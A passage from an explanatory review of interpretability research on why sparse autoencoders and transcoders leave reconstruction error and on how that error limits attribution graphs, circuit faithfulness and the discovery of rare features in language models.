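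They then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. Both parts came from one SAE with 16,000 latents, about 60 of them active per token, and were about equal in size. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on the linear part had an FVU of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the one trained on the nonlinear part. Latents from the linear part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an interpretability test, in which Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would be active.

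These differences are in the expected direction but small. An SAE trained only on unlearned features should reconstruct them well if its dictionary is large enough, but this one left more than half of the variance unexplained. An SAE trained only on clutter should produce uninterpretable latents, but the difference in interpretability was much smaller than that would imply. Both parts probably contain unlearned features and clutter, in different proportions.

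The length test separated the linear and nonlinear errors more clearly. Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the whole activation was almost perfectly predictable, and the squared length was more predictable for the linear error than for the nonlinear error. By the argument from the toy network, this suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer sparse features.

In another experiment, Engels and colleagues measured how much each part of the error matters to the model. They replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction plus one of the two parts, and compared the loss with that of the reconstruction alone. Each part recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps recovered slightly more than its share. The nonlinear error therefore matters even if the SAE created it, because the next layer still receives a wrong activation.

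The proportionality is an average over everything each part contains, so some small components may still have large effects. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) argues that SAE training tends to leave out features that have small activation values but strongly influence the output, because it is based only on activation values.

### The same tokens stay hard

A larger SAE makes smaller errors than a smaller one, but its largest errors are mostly on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of between 16,000 and about a million latents. They tried to predict the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's error by a constant. The predictions were good for all pairs, but less so when the SAEs were further apart in size.

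On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size on each token. This accounts for much of the pattern. If the roughly fixed nonlinear part dominates the error, a token on which it is large will be badly reconstructed at every width. Adding the length of the smaller SAE's nonlinear error to the prediction reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5 percent.

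If an SAE reconstructs a passage badly, switching to one with ten times as many latents is unlikely to make that passage one of the easy ones to reconstruct, which is discouraging for someone hoping to learn from the model.

### The fitted floor

Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the FVU of SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using those with about 60 active latents:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^−0.317

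where W is the number of latents in the dictionary. For W = 16,384, the power of W is about 0.046. Multiplying by 2.708 gives 0.125, for a total FVU of 0.311. For W = 1,048,576 the second term is only 0.033, and the FVU is 0.219. As W grows without limit, the second term goes to zero and the FVU approaches 0.186.

Engels and colleagues fitted the nonlinear error with a horizontal line at 0.122. The two fits together give the following breakdown. The first column of shares shows what a wider dictionary could still remove, which they attribute to unlearned features.

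| Latents | Unlearned features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Limit of the curve | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

On this account, most of the largest SAE's error comes from something other than missing dictionary entries. Halving the part that does come from missing entries takes about nine times as many latents, and getting within 0.01 of the error floor would take about 47 million.

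But the floor is an extrapolation, and no SAE in the collection reached it. The evidence for the floor is that the measured curve bends. A power law with no floor through the same two end points, 0.311 and 0.219, would give 0.261 at 131,072 latents, while the fitted curve gives 0.251. Even if a bend of this size is real, it may tell us little about what happens at a billion latents.

The floor can't be absolute in principle either, because an unlimited dictionary could act as a lookup table and reconstruct every activation perfectly, even with a single active latent. Gao and colleagues therefore expected no floor, but they added a term for one to their formula because it substantially improved the fit.

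Their floor for GPT-4 depends on k, the number of active latents:

floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × ln k)

This comes to 0.199 for k = 32 and 0.177 for k = 128, so the floor depends partly on the sparsity the researchers chose. For k = 60 the formula gives 0.189, close to the 0.186 for Gemma. The two studies used different models and prepared the activations differently, so I wouldn't read much into the match.

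### What pure noise would look like

Gao and colleagues suspected that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones cause the bend. To see how SAEs perform on data with no structure, they trained them on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, which has as many dimensions as the activations of GPT-2 small. No small set of directions recurs across samples of this noise, so a dictionary can learn very little from it.

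With 32 active latents, the error on the noise fell with dictionary size as a power law with an exponent of about −0.04. For GPT-2's activations, the exponent was about −0.26. At these exponents, making the dictionary 64 times larger multiplies the error by 0.85 for the noise and by 0.34 for GPT-2's activations.

This control shows that GPT-2's activations have far more structure than noise, since their error falls much faster. If a noise-like component were mixed into them, its error would fall so slowly that it would look constant over any measurable range. The "floor" might therefore be a very gentle slope. But the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 contains such a component, and Gao and colleagues say they do not fully understand where the constant comes from.

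Shi and colleagues explain that the lower bound on overlap between features in superposition does not predict a floor on an SAE's reconstruction error. When d feature directions of length 1 share m dimensions and d is larger than m, their squared overlaps add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For the two features stored in x = f − g, this gives 2 × 1/1 = 2, which is the exact value because each direction has a squared overlap of 1 with the other. The bound concerns the error from reading out feature values linearly, whereas an SAE's encoder is nonlinear and its error is a distance between activations. Widening the dictionary also leaves the bound unchanged, because d and m are properties of the model.

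### Dense and curved structure

Apart from rare features that the dictionary has not yet learned, the most plausible source of the remaining error is information that a model carries on nearly every token. An SAE with 60 active latents can use only 60 dictionary directions per token. If 200 weak directions all matter on a given token, the SAE has to drop at least 140 of them or approximate them jointly, and a larger dictionary doesn't raise the limit of 60.

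GPT-2 has some dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. Gao and colleagues found the same ones repeatedly when they looked at the most frequently active latents of SAEs trained in several different ways. One latent grew stronger towards the end of the text and was active on about 40 percent of tokens, and another grew weaker and was active on about 35 percent. A latent for the first token position was active on about 30 percent, and a latent for repetitive text on about 20 percent. Gao and colleagues thought the first two would have been active even more often if TopK had not cut them off at low values. An SAE can therefore learn a dense feature, but error still arises on the tokens where TopK drops that feature because other latents are stronger.

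Dense structure may also explain the 0.064 of linear error that remains in the last row of the table. If a dense component occupies its own part of the activation space, a matrix can extract it easily even though a sparse sum can't. Engels and colleagues favour this interpretation and suggest adding a non-sparse channel to SAEs to capture the component. But nobody has identified it in a trained model, so for now "dense" mostly describes how the error behaves in these fits.

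Curved features may also contribute to the error. Besides circles like the one for days of the week, Shi and colleagues cite a curved representation of a character count. Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle, and an SAE must represent it with a single active latent. With 8 evenly spaced directions, the average squared error is about 5 percent of the squared length. With 16 directions it is about 1.3 percent, and each further doubling divides the error by about four.

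A circle therefore produces no floor, because the error goes to zero as the number of latents grows. It does use up latents, and someone could mistake the 16 latents for 16 separate concepts. Surfaces with more dimensions need more latents to cover. Halving the gaps between directions on a D-dimensional surface takes 2 to the power D times as many latents, so the squared error falls as W^(−2/D). The exponent is −0.2 for D = 10 and −0.04 for D = 50, and the second value is the same as for Gao and colleagues' noise. Over a limited range of widths, a feature with many dimensions would be hard to distinguish from a floor.

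An SAE can avoid this by activating more latents at once. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, reproduce every point on the circle exactly with at most two active. The error in the one-latent version comes from curvature combined with a limit on active latents, which fits the finding that the floor drops as k rises.

### Errors that the SAE makes itself

Some of the error comes from how the SAE is trained rather than from the geometry of the model. The older penalty on total latent strength makes an SAE underestimate the strength of features it has correctly identified, because slightly weakening a latent reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Latents can also "die" during training, meaning that they stop being active on any input. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of latents die without countermeasures, but only 7 percent died in an SAE with 16 million latents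 that they trained with two changes to the procedure. The number of directions a dictionary actually uses can therefore be smaller than its nominal width.

They also found pairs of latents that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. In these pairs, the one that activated less often looked uninterpretable, and they guessed that it existed to cancel activity that the other latent should not have had.

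A poor choice of active latents seems to explain only a little of the remaining error. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search over the same dictionary, with the same number of active latents, total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent and the nonlinear part hardly changed. The directions in the dictionary and the sparsity limit are therefore more likely sources. The sparsity limit would also explain why the nonlinear error shrinks when more latents are allowed to be active.

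### Are the errors "pathological"?

In early 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original activations. Gurnee measured how much each replacement changed the model's predictions, using KL divergence. The reconstructions changed them more than the random points did, by a factor of roughly 2 to 4.5 depending on the layer. The SAE's errors therefore appeared to be unusually harmful for their size, and Gurnee called them pathological.

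The comparison depends on the kind of random noise used. Gurnee's noise was isotropic, meaning it was equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Suppose a model has 100 dimensions and ten of them account for almost everything it does. On average, only a tenth of the squared length of isotropic noise lies in those ten. An SAE's error lies mostly where activations vary, so nearly all of its squared length may lie there, and it would then do more damage than isotropic noise of the same length even if nothing else were wrong with it. Gurnee also raised this possibility.

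Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that isotropic noise did indeed affect GPT-2 much less than noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Their own method had another flaw, however. They moved each activation towards a randomly generated one, along the direction

d = x_random − x

This direction contains −x, so a step along it also erases part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that the erasure accounted for much of the effect. They replaced the direction with the difference between two other activations,

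d = x₁ − x₂

where x₁ and x₂ were either real activations from unrelated text or random vectors with the same covariance. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real ones is a mixture of feature directions, with no connection to the activation under test. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its results on directions.

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's test on about 2 million tokens and confirmed that reconstructions disturb the model much more than isotropic noise does. Most of the difference disappeared when they used the new baselines instead. In layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active latents had nearly the same average KL divergence as the matched noise. The match was looser in other layers, and they could not tell whether this was due to the baseline, the SAEs or the layers. Engels and colleagues write that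 the effect "disappears" with the better baseline, which is slightly stronger than what Lee and Heimersheim report.

So the errors are probably not pathological in Gurnee's sense, at least on average and in GPT-2 small. They do about as much damage as a random mixture of the model's own directions would. We would expect this from omitted features, but also from misjudged strengths, because both produce errors along directions that the model uses. The test therefore doesn't help to distinguish them.

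## How errors enter and spread through replacement models

An SAE at a single layer makes one error per token, and the rest of the network then runs as usual. To follow a computation from input to output, researchers need a decomposition at every layer. Each decomposition then adds an error, which later layers receive as part of their input.

### Replacing every MLP at once

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built replacement models for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, by keeping the attention layers and replacing the MLPs with transcoders. They used "cross-layer" transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A latent in a per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer.

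The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with about 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. A transcoder for Haiku with 30 million latents and 235 active per token had an error of 21.7 percent.

The transcoders had an error of 11.5 percent, and when they replaced all the MLPs, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test was deliberately hard, because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Still, errors build up because each layer adds a new one. Each transcoder also receives activations that earlier errors have altered, although it was trained only on the original model's activations.

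### A local replacement model for one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues remove the mismatch. They run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP, the attention patterns, and the normalization factors. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each token position draws from each earlier one. A normalization factor is the number by which the model divides a vector to limit its size before the next layer uses it.

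They then compute the transcoders' output ŷ from the recorded activations. At each layer and token, they add an error node, which is a constant equal to y − ŷ, where y is the true MLP output. They also hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values. The resulting local replacement model is valid only for this prompt.

Freezing these quantities makes the remaining computation much simpler. Apart from the threshold that decides whether a latent is active, everything is now addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The input to any latent is therefore a plain sum:

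input to latent t = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + (contributions from tokens) + (contributions from error nodes)

Each a is the activation of an earlier latent, and each w is the fixed strength of its connection to t on this prompt. Every term in the sum becomes an arrow in a diagram called an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt's tokens through the latents to the predicted token. Arrows lead out of error nodes but never into them, because an error node is a recorded constant, so nobody can trace a result back past one.

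### Why the exact match proves nothing

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but it would do so with any transcoder, since adding the error y − ŷ to the transcoder's output ŷ always gives the MLP's output y. If a transcoder returned zero on every input and had no active latents, the error nodes would contain the complete MLP outputs and the match would still be exact.

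Suppose an MLP doubles its input, and a badly trained transcoder returns the input unchanged. On a prompt where the input is 3, the MLP returns 6 and the transcoder returns 3, so the error node is 3 and the total is 6, matching the MLP. If the input then changes to 4, the MLP returns 8, but the transcoder returns 4 and the error node stays at 3, for a total of 7. The transcoder's flaw affects the total only when the input changes from its original value. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

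They therefore made the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original 18-layer model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The agreement got worse with each further layer. The direction of the effect drifted gradually, while its size could be far off, possibly because the normalization factors no longer adjust. Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error, but their effects matched the original model's slightly less well in direction and less well in size.

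Individual graphs did better in a narrower test. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each latent in the original model and measured the effect on later latents. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the strengths of influence in the graph. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the experiment also froze attention, and the direct effect of one latent on another then follows almost entirely from the weights. Only the indirect effects, where A changes B and B changes C, really test the graph. Setting latents to zero often did too little to change the model's answer, so the researchers had to push them to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

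A replacement model's outputs can mislead when they match the original model's, even if the match isn't guaranteed. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen-3 models write facts to a memory store, manage the entries, and read from it to answer questions. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, they report that the replacement model chose the same top token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. But when they switched off the ten main latents in the circuits for writing and reading, the probability of the model's answer changed no more than when they switched off random latents. The circuit for managing entries did have a clear effect. Writing and reading may be spread over many latents or lie outside the MLPs.

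### Error nodes in a grammar task

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured how much error nodes matter to subject-verb agreement in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. It used SAEs rather than transcoders, applied them to the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, and treated each SAE's error as a node alongside its latents.

They compared sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each node, they estimated how much the model's preference between two verb forms would change if the node took its value from the other sentence. The nodes with the largest effects form the circuit. To score it, they set everything outside the circuit to its average value and calculated

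faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average preference for the correct verb form, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1.

About 100 nodes were enough to explain most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 were enough for Gemma. Explaining half took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. This is a large reduction, but the 100 nodes include error nodes as well as latents. An error node is a whole vector that can represent many things at once, and Marks and colleagues note that comparing it with a single neuron is unfair. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the scoring, because early layers mostly process specific words and the test sentences used different words.

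When they then removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance fell severely and stayed limited no matter how many latents they added to the circuit. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers did less harm. This makes sense because an attention or MLP error concerns only what one layer adds, while the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have written. *RelP* (2025) reports the same pattern with a different method for choosing nodes, but it used the same Pythia SAEs, so it is not a fully independent check.

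The error nodes could not do the task alone either. When Marks and colleagues removed just a few latents and kept all the error nodes, the model could no longer choose the right verb. So the latents and the unexplained part each contained something different that this behaviour depended on.

The average score hides wide variation between sentences. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary replication on Gemma-2-2B, examined a circuit of about 1,000 nodes with a mean faithfulness of 0.833. Many individual scores were extreme because the formula's denominator is close to zero when the model gives the two verbs nearly equal probability. Dropping those sentences, about two thirds of the total, lowered the mean to 0.526. The circuit worked well on roughly half of the remaining sentences and failed almost completely on the others. The replication selected its nodes slightly differently,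 so its figures don't directly correct the original ones.

The circuits that people read were smaller still. For sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, Marks and colleagues labelled 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. They could describe a sensible procedure in which some latents detect the subject's number, others detect the boundaries of the clause, and the model then carries the number across to the verb. Both circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21, so this explanation covered about a fifth of the behaviour, including the contribution of error nodes.

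### Small losses per step, large losses per path

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes. For both, they take the absolute strength of each arrow, then rescale these strengths so that those of the arrows entering each node add up to 1.

The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the probability that a random path traced backwards from the output ends at a prompt token rather than an error node. Each step follows an incoming arrow with probability equal to that arrow's share of the node's input.

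The completeness and replacement scores can be far apart. Suppose the output depends on latent A, A depends on latent B, and B depends on a token, and 20 percent of the input at each of these three steps comes from an error node. The completeness score is then 0.80, while the replacement score is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 0.51.

The table compares per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents each. The fourth column is a rough calculation that is not from *Circuit Tracing*. It is the completeness score raised to the power of the mean path length, which assumes that every path has the average length and loses the average amount at each step.

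| Transcoder | Completeness score | Mean path length | Completeness to the power of path length | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The calculated values are close to the measured replacement scores, though probably partly by luck, since real paths vary in length and errors are not spread evenly. The paper also calls the scores averages but illustrates them with single graphs, and the graphs for path length and for the scores come from different prompts. Still, the calculation shows why the replacement score improved so much while the completeness score hardly moved. With the old path length of 3.7, raising completeness from 0.78 to 0.80 would raise the calculated replacement score only from 0.40 to 0.44. Shortening the path to 2.3 steps at the old completeness would raise it to 0.56.

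If completeness stayed at 0.80 per step, a ten-step path would avoid error nodes only about 11 percent of the time. Completeness would have to rise to about 0.955 to keep 90 percent of the influence over 2.3 steps.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths by merging repeated steps. For an analogy completed by naming the country whose capital is Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer graph replaced them with first-layer latents that write to all later layers. The shorter path is easier to read and has six fewer places where a missing latent could break it.

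However, the original model has no such direct connections between its MLPs. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph gives a less accurate account of how the model reaches its answer, despite its better score. Some of the rise from 0.37 to 0.61 may therefore come from shortcuts that are absent from the original model.

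People also never read the full graphs, which can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune them and count whatever they remove as error. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default pruning reduced the graph to 55 nodes and the score to 0.70. At 27 nodes, the score was 0.58.

### Where the graphs helped

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimates that graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. The prompts were not a random sample, and the published case studies come from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in these cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does.

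Some of the successes are still convincing. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered Austin, and the graph showed latents for Texas between the prompt and the answer. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas latents in the original model and activated latents for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. The intervention confirmed that they had found a real intermediate step, even though the error nodes left part of the computation unexplained.

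It is much harder to draw conclusions from a latent's absence than from its presence. In about half of the poems they studied, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for a rhyming word before the model began the line that ended with it. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or it may have planned it but the transcoder had no latent for the planned word.

In the worst cases, error nodes dominate the graph. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request, written with scrambled letters and capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was unlike the transcoder's training text.

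Researchers can also mislabel the latents that do appear. In Haiku's circuits for addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled a latent "the sum ends in 5" when it stood for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". They caught the mistake because they could check every pair of two-digit numbers. They could not check every possible input for a latent that stands for something like harmful requests, and a wrong label doesn't lower either score.

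### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention layer determines which positions to read from and what information to move from them. The local replacement model reuses the recorded choice of positions and explains only what information is moved. Its graphs can therefore show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it.

When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", language models usually continue with "Sally". Researchers have known for years that certain attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, do this by locating the word that followed "Aunt" the last time. The attribution graph for Haiku shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods explained this case better.

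The loss is more serious when nobody knows the mechanism beforehand. The researchers asked the model in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that responds to text following the letter B, but contained nothing about how the model had recognized 1945 as correct. They searched manually and found three latents that respond to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these play a crucial part. They could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. They found many other prompts where frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

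Neither the completeness score nor the replacement score measures this gap, since both count only error nodes. In the extreme case, a model made only of attention layers has no MLPs to replace and so no error nodes. Its graph would get a perfect 1 on both scores even though it left out the whole reason for the prediction. Interventions with frozen attention would not reveal the problem either.

Attention patterns can in principle be explained in terms of latents, but doing so takes a lot of computation. How strongly one position attends to another depends on pairs of latents, one at each position. With about a hundred active latents per position, there are around 10,000 pairs for every two positions in every attention head. Later studies have continued to hold attention fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applies the method to Qwen-3 models with up to 14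 billion parameters and states that the effects in its graphs are exact only for the given attention patterns and normalization factors. Mao and colleagues make the same restriction.

Attribution graphs also omit inactive latents, although a model's behavior can depend on a latent being inactive. In Haiku, latents for a known person suppress latents that would otherwise lead the model to say it can't answer. To explain why the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" latents were inactive, but the graph omits them by default. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

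### Right answers and particular mistakes

Circuits can also look better than they are because researchers mostly test them where the model succeeds. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested whether circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes. Their circuits consist of attention heads or connections between parts of the model, not transcoder latents. As in the grammar task, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with a value such as an average.

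Zhang and colleagues' main example is a well-known task for GPT-2 small. In a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bone to", the model should continue with "Mary". They compared four circuits for this task, one assembled by hand by earlier researchers and three found by automated methods. With average values outside the circuit, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. The handmade circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced 15.2 percent of the model's errors.

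An average score can't show this, because GPT-2 chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1 percent of the time and reproduce none of its errors. It would describe how to do the task but omit some of what determines this model's behavior.

Rarity alone does not explain the gap, which also appears where errors are common. On a set of difficult science questions, 38 percent of the examples used to find a circuit for the model Gemma-2 were errors, yet a circuit with 1 percent of the connections preserved 80.3 percent of the correct choices and only 54.4 percent of the wrong ones. A better explanation for some of the gap is that models often make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, so even a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers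 that were equally close, several gaps on the science questions shrank, but gaps remained for every circuit on the names task. One circuit for completing Python documentation was an exception, reproducing errors and correct answers at similar but fairly low rates of 69.4 and 65.6 percent.

Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the missing errors by searching for attention heads that the handmade circuit had left out and restoring 63 combinations of head and token position. On new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3 percent of the errors.

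They then looked at how the restored parts produced 137 newly recovered errors. In many cases, the object in the sentence affected the choice of name, although it is irrelevant to the task. They replaced the information the restored heads took from the object with information from a version of the sentence that had "snack" in place of a word such as "bone". After this change, the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. The original circuit left out these influences because they hardly matter to average performance, but they decided the answer on these prompts.

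Nobody has yet shown whether graphs built from transcoder latents have the same weakness. Ameisen and colleagues compared next-token predictions only where the original model was right, and Mao and colleagues traced circuits only for correct answers.

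## Why rare features are the last to be found

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training tends to use them where they lower the loss most. Because the loss is averaged over tokens, a feature that occurs on many tokens counts more than a rare one. The difference is large enough that some of the knowledge in a model is missing from every dictionary trained so far.

### What one latent is worth

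Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive this from the training objective with three simplifying assumptions. Each latent responds to only one feature, its direction lies in the part of the space that this feature occupies, and different features are at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras, the squared error on a token is then the sum of a separate squared error for each feature present. Averaging over tokens gives

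average loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where p is the share of tokens on which a feature is present, n is the number of latents assigned to it, and L(n) is the loss it causes, with that many latents, each time it occurs.

In the simplest case, a feature is present at a fixed strength s on a fraction p of inputs and absent from the rest. If the SAE has no latent for the feature, each occurrence adds s² to the squared error. Ignoring the sparsity penalty for now, adding a latent for it removes this error and so lowers the average loss by p × s². An SAE with N latents therefore does best by giving one to each of the N features with the largest p × s². If all features are equally strong, these are the N most common.

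Suppose two features both have strength 3, but one occurs once in a thousand tokens and the other once in a hundred million. A latent for the first lowers the average loss by 0.009, and a latent for the second lowers it by 0.00000009, which is 100,000 times less. To lower the loss by as much as the common feature, the rare one would have to be about 316 times as strong.

Real features overlap, which breaks the third assumption. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a related result that allows limited overlap. A dictionary with close to the best possible loss must recover every feature whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit in it. This guarantee is much weaker than the simple rule. If frequencies fall as 1/rank², it covers a number of features proportional to √N instead of N, although the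 dictionaries recovered far more in simulations.

A rare feature is also slow to learn, even when the dictionary has room for it. Each training step adjusts a latent's direction by an average over many tokens, so the adjustment is proportional to the feature's frequency. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove that under plain gradient descent, if the most common feature is N times as frequent as the rarest, the slowest direction takes at least N times as long to learn as the fastest. For the two features above, N is 100,000. Many SAEs are trained with the Adam optimizer, which reduces this difference but does not eliminate it.

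Some features hardly appear in the training data. The larger Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens, in which a feature that occurs once per thousand tokens would appear about 8 million times and one that occurs once per 100 million tokens would appear about 80 times. Image models have the same problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a search for a latent for birds with purple underparts, which very few photographs in the dataset show. None of the four images retrieved for the best-matching latent showed a bird with purple underparts.

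### Rare features and small features

A rare feature is seldom active, while a small feature is weak when it is active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that generates artificial activations, sets frequency and strength independently. The product p × s² doesn't distinguish between rare and small features, since it equals 1 both for a feature of strength 1 that is active on every token and for a feature of strength 1,000 that is active on one token in a million.

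The sparsity rule does treat them differently. Under the older penalty, which is λ times the total strength of the active latents, a feature of strength s whose latent has strength z costs (s − z)² + λz each time it occurs. This cost is lowest at z = s − λ/2, so the latent lowers the average loss by

p × (s − λ/2)² if s is greater than λ/2, and by 0 otherwise.

With λ = 2, a feature of strength 3 that occurs once in a hundred million tokens gives a gain of 0.00000004. This is tiny but positive, so a large enough dictionary should include the feature. A feature of strength 1 gives no gain even if it is present on every token, so enlarging the dictionary never helps to capture it.

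A TopK SAE may have no latent for a strong rare feature, even though the feature would easily rank among the top k on the few tokens where it occurs. More latents would help with this. A small feature may have a latent that is left out on nearly every token because others are more active, so it would help to allow more active latents per token. Missing a rare feature can cause a large error on a handful of tokens, while missing a small one causes a slight error on many.

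### Coffee shops and street corners

Olah estimated how many features are missing in his essay on dark matter, in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The 13-million-feature dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops there and could answer questions about street intersections. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion, and the missing ones are correspondingly rarer. He thought the true number was probably higher.

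Claude's knowledge of people gave a similar hint. Claude knew who Chris Olah was, but the dictionary was not close to having a feature for him. Olah also suggested there might be features for memorized material, which could be numerous and extremely sparse.

Olah concluded that rare features might be the vast majority of all features, although less important because they are uncommon. Features below some frequency might be effectively impossible to find unless someone invented a form of dictionary learning that was orders of magnitude more efficient, which he considered possible but very uncertain.

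### Counting concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Two months earlier, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had measured how a concept's frequency affects its chance of having its own latent. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To look for a concept's latent, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet explained each latent, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. A latent for "mid-20th century physicists" did not count as a Feynman latent, but one for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just barely did.

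The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues then tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching a sample of text for its name. This method was crude, since a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. Still, elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely did not.

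Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that had not died in training. The table shows what this rule implies.

| Latents | Dead latents | Live latents | 1 ÷ live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 token in 1.03 million |
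| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 token in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 token in 12 million |

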